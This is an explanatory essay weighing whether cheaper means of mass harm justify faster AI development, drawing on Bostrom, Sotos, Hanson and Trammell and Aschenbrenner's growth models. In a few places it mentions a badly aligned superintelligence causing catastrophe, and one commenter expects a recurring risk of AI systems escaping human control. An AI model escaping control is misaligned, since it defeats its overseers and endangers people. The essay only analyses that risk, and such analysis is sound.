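# Does the falling cost of catastrophic harm argue for faster AI development?

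## The argument from the falling cost of mass harm

Many technologies are dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. Gene editing can repair an inherited disorder or alter a virus. Software that finds security holes helps both the engineer who patches them and the criminal who breaks in. As tools like these get cheaper and easier to use, the ability to kill on a very large scale may spread from a few governments to small groups, and perhaps eventually to individuals.

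Some people who expect mass harm to keep getting cheaper make the falling-cost argument, which holds that humanity should therefore develop protective AI sooner. They think sufficiently advanced AI could protect the world from cheap weapons, so each year without it is a year of avoidable exposure. Critics reply that AI is helping to make harm cheaper, that it brings dangers of its own, and that governments and scientists have held back other dangerous technologies. They favor restraint, which means any deliberate limit on developing or spreading a technology, from screening the buyers of synthetic DNA to a full pause in research.

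The dispute is mostly about frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost all mental work). Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and methods for doing this are still imperfect. A badly aligned superintelligence could itself cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. Both camps therefore want to avoid much the same outcome, but they disagree about which approach makes it more likely.

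### The argument in five steps

1. The skill, money and materials that a person needs in order to cause mass harm fall over time. (Fact)
2. Some people will always want to cause it. (Fact)
3. The yearly chance of a catastrophe therefore rises until something stops it. (Fact, inferred from steps 1 and 2)
4. Advanced AI could stop it. (Fact, but a forecast)
5. Humanity should therefore reach that AI sooner. (Policy)

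One can accept steps 1 to 4 and still reject step 5, because the policy needs support that the factual steps do not supply. Building the AI sooner must remove more danger than it adds. The AI must also offer protection that policing, vaccines or controls on materials could not offer at lower risk. And the "could" in step 4 must be strengthened to something closer to "probably would", because even if an AI designs a vaccine in an afternoon, the vaccine protects nobody until factories have made the doses. Some proponents rely on superintelligence for this protection, which increases both the potential benefits and the potential dangers of the AI in step 4.

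Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recently stated the first two steps. In remarks quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he said biology worries him most because it could be so destructive and is hard to defend against. He argued that most individual attackers are disturbed and unpredictable, and that the unskilled ones might gain the most from AI that makes killing easier. On this account, AI is itself a cause of step 1. If he is right, faster AI development brings both the protection and the problem sooner.

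### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that none has happened yet. For deliberate attacks, a rough formula is:

**hazard rate = number of people able × yearly chance that each tries × chance of success**

Suppose 10,000 people could build a catastrophic weapon, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The hazard rate is then 0.001 per year. If cheaper tools give a million people that ability and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 0.1 per year.

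Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time. If the cumulative risk is X, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−X). A hazard rate of 0.001 per year adds up to 0.1 over a century, which gives a probability of about 9.5%. At 0.1 per year, the total is 10 and catastrophe is almost certain.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, modeled a version of this with two terms: the number of individuals, groups or states that control a means of ending civilization, and the yearly chance that each of them uses it. He assumed that every attempt succeeds, so the chance of success is an addition to his model. The median survival time in years is roughly 0.7 divided by the product of his two terms. For nuclear weapons, he estimated that about two people have this control, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Median survival is then at least a thousand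 years only if each leader's yearly chance of starting a nuclear war is at most 0.00035.

Biology could put far more people in a position to cause catastrophic harm. Sotos found about 1.5 million names on scientific articles about genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015, and almost 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more articles. If some new technique enabled 10,000 people to end civilization, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of doing it, median survival would be about 700 years, with a 1% chance that civilization would end within ten years. If the number of people able to do it grew by just 1% a year, a median of 600 years would drop to about 190.

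None of this is a forecast, because nobody has measured the yearly chance that a capable person attempts an attack, and publishing on genetics is far from being able to build a weapon, as Sotos acknowledges. The multiplication also assumes that ability and intention are unrelated, which is doubtful. Someone who wants to destroy the world may study biology for that purpose, and Sotos notes that a single such person, if certain to act, reduces the survival time in his model to zero. One attack might also inspire others, so the people in the formula may not act independently.

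Even so, the formula is useful for sorting policies, because most of them act mainly on one term.

| Policy | Term it acts on | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing laboratories, screening DNA orders, guarding weapons material | Number able | Fewer people can get what they need |
| Pausing work on a dangerous technology | Number able | The number stops growing by that route, but existing tools remain |
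| Background checks, threat of punishment | Yearly chance of trying | Those with access are less likely to misuse it |
| Surveillance and policing | Chance of success | The authorities stop more plots before an attack |
| Vaccines, disease monitoring, software patches | Chance of success | More attacks fail or do limited damage |
| Protective AI | Mostly chance of success | Faster detection and better defenses |

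More capable AI belongs in two places in the table. It may lower the chance that an attempt at mass harm succeeds, but it may also raise the number of people able to make one if anyone can ask it for help. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, make the second effect hard to reverse because a developer cannot recall the copies.

### Moore's Law of Mad Science

The best-known slogan for the trend is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Moore's Law of Mad Science", set out in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). According to it, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every year and a half. The name refers to Moore's Law, the observation that computing power grows exponentially.

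Taken literally, this would very quickly increase the number of people able to cause catastrophic harm. IQ scales set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about one person in 32,000 scores above 160, or some 250,000 people worldwide. If the threshold started at 160 and fell at this steady rate, it would reach 145 after twenty-two and a half years. About one person in 740 scores above 145, or roughly 11 million people, which is more than forty times as many.

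Yudkowsky calls the law a "serious-joke." Even if aliens confirmed that it was exactly true, he writes, nobody could use it to predict when the Earth would be destroyed, because nobody knows what the minimum IQ is today. People would know only that they had a serious problem and that it was getting worse. This weakens the law as an argument for speed. There may be decades to develop protective AI slowly if the threshold is still far above what any person or small group can manage, but if it is close, there may not be enough time even at full speed.

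A forum post, *open problems in the law of mad science*, lists other questions that the slogan leaves open. The size of the drop and the interval between drops have surely changed over the centuries, and it is unclear what they depend on. The post tentatively suggests economic growth, which would mean that lifting people out of poverty conflicts with keeping the world safe. It also contrasts the law with a hypothetical from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks what would happen if nuclear weapons were tiny and cost a dollar. The law of mad science is the stronger claim that their price and size are in fact falling.

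### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible invention. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck rather than careful policy.

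Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Szilard could not have warned his colleagues without spreading the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would have led every dismissed student to guess at the reason. Confiscating the world's glass and batteries would have been nearly impossible, and sooner or later somebody would have started destroying cities.

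The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He describes that condition, which is the world's present one, by three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns.
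- The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act from self-interest, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be more than about 8,000 people worldwide. Their motives could be ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity about what would happen.

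Bostrom sets the threshold for "devastation" below extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a loss of more than half of global economic output that lasts over a decade. The less damage an attack does, the easier it has to be to threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a germ that kills billions in a year's work, civilization would probably not last more than a few years. The formula above fits the germ best because one successful attack would be enough to cause devastation, while city-sized bombs would require hundreds.

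Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities in which destruction does not get easier. A technology might give a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first, or tempt billions of people into an activity that does a little damage each time. The falling-cost argument covers only the case in which small groups gain the power to cause mass harm.

Halving the residual of would-be destroyers halves the hazard rate, but Bostrom estimates that it would cut the overall risk from this kind of technology by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could vary by several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers makes a difference only in the narrow range of cases where there were just enough of them. With a cumulative hazard of 10, for example, halving it to 5 still leaves a probability of catastrophe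 above 99%.

Bostrom then considers four responses: restricting technology, changing what people want, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks the first two offer only limited protection. Halting all invention would be unrealistic, and so damaging that he would count it as an existential catastrophe in its own right. That leaves policing good enough to stop nearly every plot, and global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate. In his deliberately unpleasant example of such policing, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI software scans the feeds, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that covering the whole world would take less than 1% of its economic output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year.

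So the paper's conclusion is about policing and governance, not speed. With both in place, Bostrom argues, technological development could safely continue even in a vulnerable world. When he discusses timing, he notes that if civilization is gradually getting better at handling black balls, there is reason to delay the riskiest technologies, or at least not to accelerate them. People who cite him in support of faster AI have to add their own premise that AI is the best available way out of the semi-anarchic condition. He also does not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe suggest that governments might begin with partial measures in biotechnology, such as verification powers for the Biological Weapons Convention and limits on who may own a DNA synthesis machine.

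### Doubts about the trend

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He was skeptical of warnings from many people in the technology world that small groups could do ever more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs and computers. He wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms.

He later added two other doubters to the post. The writer Kevin Kelly had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than two hundred or two thousand years ago. Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, had plotted a standard index of weapon lethality over history. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong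 trend in the damage that small actors can do.

This weakens the falling-cost argument more than it weakens Bostrom's. His hypothesis needs only one black ball somewhere in the urn, which is compatible with a flat historical record. Step 1 of the falling-cost argument is a claim about a trend, so anyone who makes it needs to supply the data series Hanson asks for. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), gives a partial answer. Dangerous weapons are rarely found by chance, because people need scientific understanding to know where to look, so a flat record is weak evidence about what better science will find. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium, where fire is practically unknown. The inhabitants would have no reason to fear a planet-wide blaze until they understood enough chemistry to start one.

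That answer shows that the danger is possible, not that it is growing. Nielsen also treats the opposite view as possible. He calls it the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that it is extremely unlikely that anyone will ever find capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even under today's weak governance. He regards the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum. In general, the question seems to be open and to require a separate answer for each technology.

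Hanson also fears that governance policy designed around extreme and unlikely scenarios will go wrong, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. One can imagine too much governance ending civilization as well as too little. He thinks Bostrom looked for new benefits of stronger governance without looking equally hard for new dangers, though Bostrom concedes that a world government could become a single point of failure and that universal surveillance would help despots. Hanson's worry applies to both sides of the AI debate, because a worldwide pause needs somebody to enforce it, and an AI system that reliably prevents mass attacks would have many of the powers that worry him.

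### State risk, transition risk and the case for restraint

State risk is danger that builds up while the world stays at a given level of technology. Transition risk, sometimes called step risk, is the danger of moving to a new technology. If pathogens are cheap to make and good defenses do not exist, every additional year adds state risk. Switching on the first superintelligence carries a transition risk, which may be about as large in 2050 as in 2030 unless people use the intervening years to make it safer.

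*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies this split to AI and credits it to Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose growth model shows that faster progress can lower cumulative risk. Slower research means more months at each level of capability, which adds state risk. Transition risk depends on how far the technology moves, not how fast. The core of the case for speed is therefore that delay would only increase total risk if nothing else changed.

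The case for restraint is that a pause gives safety research time, and that research can reduce both transition risk and state risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause as stopping transition risk, while state risk continues at the frozen level of capability and falls as safety knowledge grows. Its baseline assumes that uncontrolled development has a 75% probability of catastrophe, equivalent to a cumulative risk of 1.39. In that baseline, a year of dedicated safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. If all the danger still lay ahead and the year itself were free of risk, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 39%. The model counts only the danger from AI systems themselves, and leaves out the pathogens and other cheap weapons that make some people want to hurry.

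People who favor restraint can grant that those weapons are getting cheaper but argue that AI may help attackers well before it helps defenders. An attacker needs only one working method, while defenders against a new disease, as Sotos describes, must detect it, identify the agent, develop and test a remedy, and manufacture and distribute perhaps billions of doses before the disease takes hold. Faster AI could then raise the hazard rate first and lower it only later. Economic growth may also raise the hazard rate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which advanced AI does nothing to reduce existential risk and the hazard rate climbs with consumption, so faster growth makes extinction more likely. Restraint also keeps options open, because a society that has waited too long can still speed up if it survives the wait, whereas nobody can undo the release of a badly aligned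 superintelligence.

For AI, this usually means pacing, or controlling when developers build systems above a given capability, for instance by limiting compute (the chips and power they use to train and run AI). Pacing has drawbacks beyond the added state risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a pause in all science during a "time of perils", when new technology adds to the yearly chance of dying. The pause also slows economic growth and the long decline in ordinary mortality, after a lag because discoveries take years to reach people. A pause confined to frontier AI should do less harm, but how much less depends on how much of future medicine would have come from AI.

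Another policy, differential technological development, would speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones instead of setting one speed for everything. Bostrom would boost disease monitoring and the detection of secret weapons programs, and would discourage work on laser methods of enriching uranium. Even if every possible technology eventually gets built, the order matters because a defense is more useful if it arrives before the weapon. Nielsen argues that markets supply too little safety because it is largely a public good, and that altruism alone will not make up the difference. The policy is hard to apply to AI because the same general-purpose model may design both vaccines and viruses.

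Whether it is safer to build protective AI now or wait depends partly on the yearly risk from cheap weapons. Suppose that protective AI would end this risk on the day it arrives, that building it now carries a cumulative transition risk of 0.10, and that ten more years of safety work would cut the transition risk to 0.08. If the hazard rate from cheap weapons is 0.001 per year, the delay adds 0.01 and removes 0.02 of transition risk, so waiting is safer. If the rate is 0.01 per year, the delay adds 0.10, and the safety work would have to eliminate the transition risk entirely to offset it.

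## The growth model in which faster progress lowers total risk

The comparison between ten years of delay and one transition is simple because it treats the yearly risk from cheap weapons as fixed. Under the falling-cost argument, that risk rises over time, and good enough protection would later bring it down again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, modeled how the speed of progress affects total risk when the hazard rate changes with technology. They found that faster progress usually lowers total risk, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous. Their paper is the closest thing the falling-cost argument has to a proof, so its assumptions matter a good deal.

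### Counting risk by technology level instead of by year

The simplest version of the model contains no economics. The level of technology, A, rises without limit, and the hazard rate depends only on A. A given level may combine dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, with protections, such as fast vaccine development, and the hazard rate is the net result. The probability that civilization never destroys itself is e^(−X), where X is now the cumulative risk over the whole future. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out natural catastrophes, citing an estimate that the natural extinction rate is below one in 870,000 per year.) Survival is possible only if X is finite, which requires the hazard rate to fall toward zero fairly quickly.

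X is normally a sum over years. But technology passes through each level exactly once on its way up, so one can also sum over levels. The faster technology is moving when it reaches a level, the less time the world spends there, and each level therefore contributes its hazard rate divided by the speed:

**X = ∫ h(A) dt = ∫ h(A) ÷ v(A) dA**

Here h(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A, and v(A) is the speed at which technology passes that level. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.01 per year throughout a dangerous range of technology that takes twenty years to cross. Crossing it adds 0.2 to cumulative risk, which corresponds to an 18% chance of catastrophe. If the crossing takes ten years at the same hazard rate, it adds only 0.1, or a 9.5% chance, because people are exposed to the danger for half as long.

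In this model, such an acceleration makes the hazard rate climb faster over the next few years but lowers the total risk. People living through it could therefore mistake the short-term rise in danger for a rise in total risk. The reduction depends on the progress lasting. If technology leapt ahead for a year and then dropped back to its old path, the world would have spent a year at a more dangerous level and would still have the whole range to cross.

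All this assumes that X is finite. If the hazard rate doesn't fall fast enough, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make X finite. For example, suppose the hazard rate at level A is 1/A per year. If A grows as 1 + t, where t is the number of years from now, the hazard rate falls too slowly and X is infinite. If A grows as (1 + t)², X is 1, and civilization has a 37% chance of surviving indefinitely.

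Permanent stagnation is the worst case in this model. If technology stops forever at a level with hazard rate h, cumulative risk after T years is h × T, which grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain however small h is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the century again. If the century were replayed enough times, one replay would presumably end in catastrophe.

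However, "eventually" can be a very long time if h is small. A pause that ends also differs from stagnation, because it adds only a finite amount of risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's commentary on the paper, nonetheless treats the stagnation result as an argument against any pause in technology, on the grounds that waiting compounds risk.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so. The hazard rate starts at 0.001 per year. If cheaper tools multiply the number of people by ten every decade, there will be 100,000 of them in year 20, and the hazard rate will be 0.1 per year. The cumulative hazard over those twenty years is 0.43, which corresponds to a 35% chance of catastrophe.

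If technology moves at half that speed, the number of people able to cause a catastrophe grows tenfold every twenty years. By year 20 the number is only 10,000, cumulative risk is 0.078, and the chance of catastrophe is about 7.5%. By year 40 the number reaches the same 100,000 as in the fast world, but it has taken twice as long to pass through every level. Cumulative risk is therefore 0.86, exactly double the fast world's figure at that level, and the chance of catastrophe is about 58%.

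| | Tenfold every 10 years | Tenfold every 20 years | Frozen at 1,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of catastrophe by year 20 | 35% | 7.5% | 2% |
| Chance by the time 100,000 people are able | 35% (year 20) | 58% (year 40) | Never gets there |
| Even odds of catastrophe, if no protection ever comes | Year 22 | Year 38 | Year 693 |

Faster progress therefore looks riskier if we compare the two worlds at the same date, but safer if we compare them at the same level of technology. The right comparison depends on what brings protection. Suppose the technology that enables 100,000 people to cause a catastrophe also provides a defense that ends the danger. The fast world then has a 65% chance of survival, and the slow world has a 42% chance. If no level of technology provides such a defense, both worlds are doomed, but the slow one has about sixteen more years before the chance of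 catastrophe reaches 50%.

The frozen column weakens the stagnation result as a practical argument. The frozen world would need 430 years to accumulate the risk that the fast world accumulates in twenty, and it is doomed only if nobody finds a better option in those centuries. The main difficulty with the freeze is holding the number at 1,000 for that long, which the model does not address.

If progress froze later, when 100,000 people were able to cause a catastrophe, the hazard rate would stay at 0.1 per year and the chance of catastrophe would reach 50% within seven years. The case for continuing gets stronger the further the world is into the dangerous range, provided that further progress eventually brings the risk down.

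### Why a richer world might be safer

Nothing in the simple model gives a reason to expect a far side. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if technology has so far raised the hazard rate, the simple model would have people accelerate on the "blind hope" that the trend reverses. They therefore add a planner, a stand-in for whoever sets policy, who can give up some consumption to buy safety. The planner might ban a risky production process or pay for pandemic detection. The hazard rate becomes

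**hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β**

where x is the share of potential consumption that society keeps. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the danger, and β measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it. Even with technology making things steadily worse, they find that the best policy produces a hazard rate that rises and then falls. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the curve that economists use for pollution, which tends to get worse as poor countries industrialize and better once they are rich enough to mind.

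The reason is that safety is a luxury good. When people are poor, extra consumption is valuable and their future is worth less to them, so the planner accepts dangerous technologies as they arrive. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose by dying, so the planner gives up more and more consumption for safety. Faster growth makes this shift happen sooner. It also makes the planner somewhat more careful today, because people have a better future to lose.

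Whether safety improves quickly enough depends on a parameter called γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially, and long-term survival is possible. If γ equals 1, the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, and if γ is below 1, it settles at some positive level. In both cases catastrophe is certain even under the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics, but economists infer γ from ordinary choices about money, which are weak evidence about whether civilization will survive.

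They also run a simulation that begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They choose the parameters so that the hazard rate today is about 0.1% per year, a figure often cited from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. The rate peaks at a little under 0.2% about 25 years from now, then declines. The probability of surviving from today onward is about 65%. In the simulation, nobody sacrifices anything for safety until the peak. This is obviously wrong as history, but they explain that small changes to the formula would fix it without affecting the long run.

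A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise the survival probability in this simulation by about 0.7 percentage points. That is a large benefit if the entire future is at stake, but it leaves little margin for error. The leap removes 0.011 of cumulative risk, so a one-off catastrophe risk of just over 1% from achieving it would cancel the gain. To justify racing to superintelligence with this paper, someone would have to believe that the race adds less risk than that, or that the hazard rate from everything else is much higher than 0.1%.

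Long-run safety in the model also requires sacrificing consumption. With the simulation's parameters, technology grows at 2% per year in the long run but consumption grows at only 0.8%, because the planner spends a rising share of potential output on preventing catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing severe regulation sooner.

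### The time of perils

The "time of perils" is the idea, made famous by the astronomer Carl Sagan, that humanity is passing through a short dangerous period and will be safe afterward. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argued that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it, contrary to what many people assume. If every later century is about as dangerous as this one, surviving this one adds only a little to how long humanity can expect to last.

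The exception is a world where the danger soon drops for good. Harris (2023), summarizing Thorstad's argument in *Summary*, puts the requirement as fewer than fifty centuries of elevated risk, followed by less than 1% per century. Thorstad thought the Kuznets curve was the best of several reasons to expect such a drop, but he was still unconvinced. He was criticizing a draft that Aschenbrenner wrote alone, in which consumption drives the risk. Thorstad thinks technology drives the worst risks, since bioterrorism becomes more dangerous as people get better at making and distributing biological materials, whatever they consume. He also doubts that spending more on safety will always be enough. For instance, technology for deflecting asteroids would probably be used in mining and war, which might increase the risk from asteroids. It is also unclear whether real governments would behave like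 the model's planner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner replied in a footnote that Thorstad was addressing an earlier draft and that they believe the current model is robust to his criticism. This seems right about the source of the risk, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly. But they now assume that safety effort can be enough. The model requires β to be larger than α, which means that if people held consumption at its present level and put all further growth into safety, the hazard rate would fall. Otherwise, they note, only giving up consumption altogether could prevent a catastrophe, and speed would make no difference. That is a fair reason to set this case aside when the question is speed, but it isn't evidence that β is larger than α in the real world.

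They largely concede the point about real governments, citing work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that the policy response to existential risk is far from optimal even by ordinary standards. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum page about the 2019 draft, had raised the related problem that countries may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, a fear that can persist however rich they become. Greater wealth may therefore not remove the obstacle if the obstacle is coordination between countries.

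The falling-cost argument relies on a different route to safety, in which AI itself ends the time of perils. Thorstad mentioned this only in a footnote and declined to address it. Larks, commenting on Harris's summary, complained that this left out the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. Another commenter, titotal, thought it wishful to expect AI to push every other risk almost to zero forever. He pointed to a calculation in which AI permanently cuts the risk from 20% to 10% per century. The expected value of the future then rises from four centuries' worth to nine, which is good but far from astronomical. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms, X is still infinite, because halving a permanent hazard rate only delays the catastrophe. To prevent it, protective AI has to keep driving the rate down.

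Wei Dai, a computer scientist who joined the same discussion, asked what could plausibly cause a 10% risk per century for the rest of time. He argued that once a civilization has developed nearly all the technology it can, no new technology will surprise it, and it can build defenses against all the dangers it knows about. He put the chance that some threat has no affordable defense at perhaps 20%. This is a reasonable answer about the very long run, but it doesn't address how much risk a civilization faces before then.

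AI itself also poses a danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that superintelligence is a one-time risk, because either it is impossible or humanity survives its arrival, and in both cases the danger is over. A commenter on Harris's summary, a software engineer working in AI, disagreed. He expected the risk of AI systems escaping control to recur for as long as people are much less capable than the AI. If he is right, reaching such AI early means a new state risk starts accumulating early, and faster progress helps only if better technology later removes that risk.

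### Protection that comes by the calendar

Even if the world will eventually become safe, acceleration helps only if it makes that happen sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own result. They set the hazard rate equal to the technology level multiplied by a safety factor, which shrinks over time t as 1/(1 + t)². The safety factor represents policies and tools that improve every year, regardless of how fast the rest of technology advances.

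If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the hazard rate falls as (1 + t)^(−1.5), cumulative risk is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate falls only as 1/√(1 + t). Cumulative risk is infinite, so the acceleration makes catastrophe certain. Stagnation, which was fatal in the simple model, is the safest of these paths. With technology frozen at its starting level of 1, cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%.

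The same reversal appears in the worked example if protection arrives in year 20 however fast technology advances. The chance of catastrophe by then is 35% in the fast world and 7.5% in the slow one. Much of the disagreement about speed is over which kinds of protection would take just as long even if technology advanced faster. Treaties and new legal institutions probably would, at least in part, because politicians have to negotiate and courts have to settle cases. Vaccine design depends more on technology, though trials still take time. Alignment research may be somewhere in between, because better AI gives researchers more to study and more help, but people still need time to check the results.

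The theorem is also limited to perfectly balanced acceleration, which moves everything that affects the hazard rate forward together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that promoting vaccine technologies while discouraging the technologies used to engineer pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk by more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Their model is therefore compatible with differential technological development, and arguably recommends it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reaches a similar view after discussing the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought banning technologies was contrary to the whole spirit of the industrial age and that people would have to muddle through. The paper argues that even if he was right, several years of differential development could be quite valuable if transformative AI might arrive soon.

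Building frontier AI faster isn't a balanced acceleration. It might come close if AI sped up every kind of research and institution equally, but some parts of the defense would probably lag. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh treats the probability of extinction as depending on two stocks, dangerous capability and defensive capacity. Like Nielsen, he thinks markets supply too little protection, while profit and strategic advantage push companies to build up capability. If so, an acceleration left to the market would increase dangerous capability more than defensive capacity. Leigh reads the January 2026 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper as showing that faster growth can raise or reduce existential risk, depending on how it affects protection.

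Some other readings of the paper are less careful. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter post about the paper, has the subtitle "the solution to AI risk", and 2PM tells business executives that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that people who care only about existential risk should often cheer technological advances, but they also support measures against particular dangers when those measures are well targeted and barely slow general progress. A limit on one risky technology could easily meet that test. Whether a limit on frontier AI would meet it depends on how much other progress relies on frontier AI.

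### When speed itself is dangerous

The model so far covers only the risk of being at a given level of technology. To add transition risk, which comes from moving between levels, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate also proportional to the speed of progress raised to an exponent ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level, so the risk from a given stretch of progress changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1).

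| Exponent ζ | Yearly hazard rate when speed doubles | Total risk over the same progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (pure state risk) | Unchanged | Halved |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times higher | About 30% lower |
| 1 | Doubled | Unchanged |
| 2 | Four times higher | Doubled |

An exponent of 1 corresponds to what the economist Charles Jones calls Russian roulette. Each new technology is one pull of the trigger, and each pull is equally likely to kill however quickly it follows the last. Speed therefore doesn't change the total risk, but stopping lowers it by avoiding the remaining pulls. An exponent above 1 means that experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than one after another. This could happen if the first experiment would have taught people how to run the second safely, or if a rushed laboratory makes more mistakes.

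For AI, an exponent above 1 seems quite plausible, since a company that trains its next model before it understands the last one loses a chance to correct its methods. But nobody has measured the exponent ζ for AI or anything else. The table also leaves out state risk from other sources, which is still a reason to go faster.

A year later, in a revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) restated their main result as the claim that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. In a passage from the revision that 2PM quotes, they explain that this rate may be finite if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

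The safest speed could be positive and still be slower than today's, so to argue for going faster, one also needs to know whether today's speed is above or below the safest one. Suppose that crossing some range of technology at today's speed involves 0.10 of state risk and 0.025 of transition risk, with ζ equal to 2. At m times today's speed, the total risk is 0.10/m + 0.025m. It is 0.125 at today's speed, falls to its minimum of 0.10 at double the speed, and returns to 0.125 at four times the speed. Beyond that, the risk is higher than at today's speed. If the transition risk at today's speed were 0.20 instead of 0.025, the safest speed would be about 30% slower than today's.

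Good policy can strengthen the case for speed. Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With the simulation's β and γ, this threshold is 5, which is much more permissive than a threshold of 1. It is higher because a planner who sees several dangerous projects underway at once will give up more consumption for safety, and in the model the same safety effort covers all of them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that this is realistic for only some measures. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases helps against every biological experiment in progress, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. They describe the model as "in no sense a thorough study" of transition risk.

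The growth model also has only one planner. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing companies instead. In that model, giving each company more resources always makes advanced AI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on the size of the market.

### What waiting can teach

Trammell and Aschenbrenner take the hazard rate at each level of technology as known. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, instead assume that a technology is either good or bad for society and nobody yet knows which. Society can learn more by scaling the technology up (learning by doing) or by letting time pass with the scale held fixed (learning by waiting). Scaling up is risky because it cannot be undone if the technology turns out to be bad, but waiting delays the benefits if the technology is good. Some side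 effects may appear only after a technology has been at a large scale for a long time, so neither a short large trial nor a long small one would reveal them.

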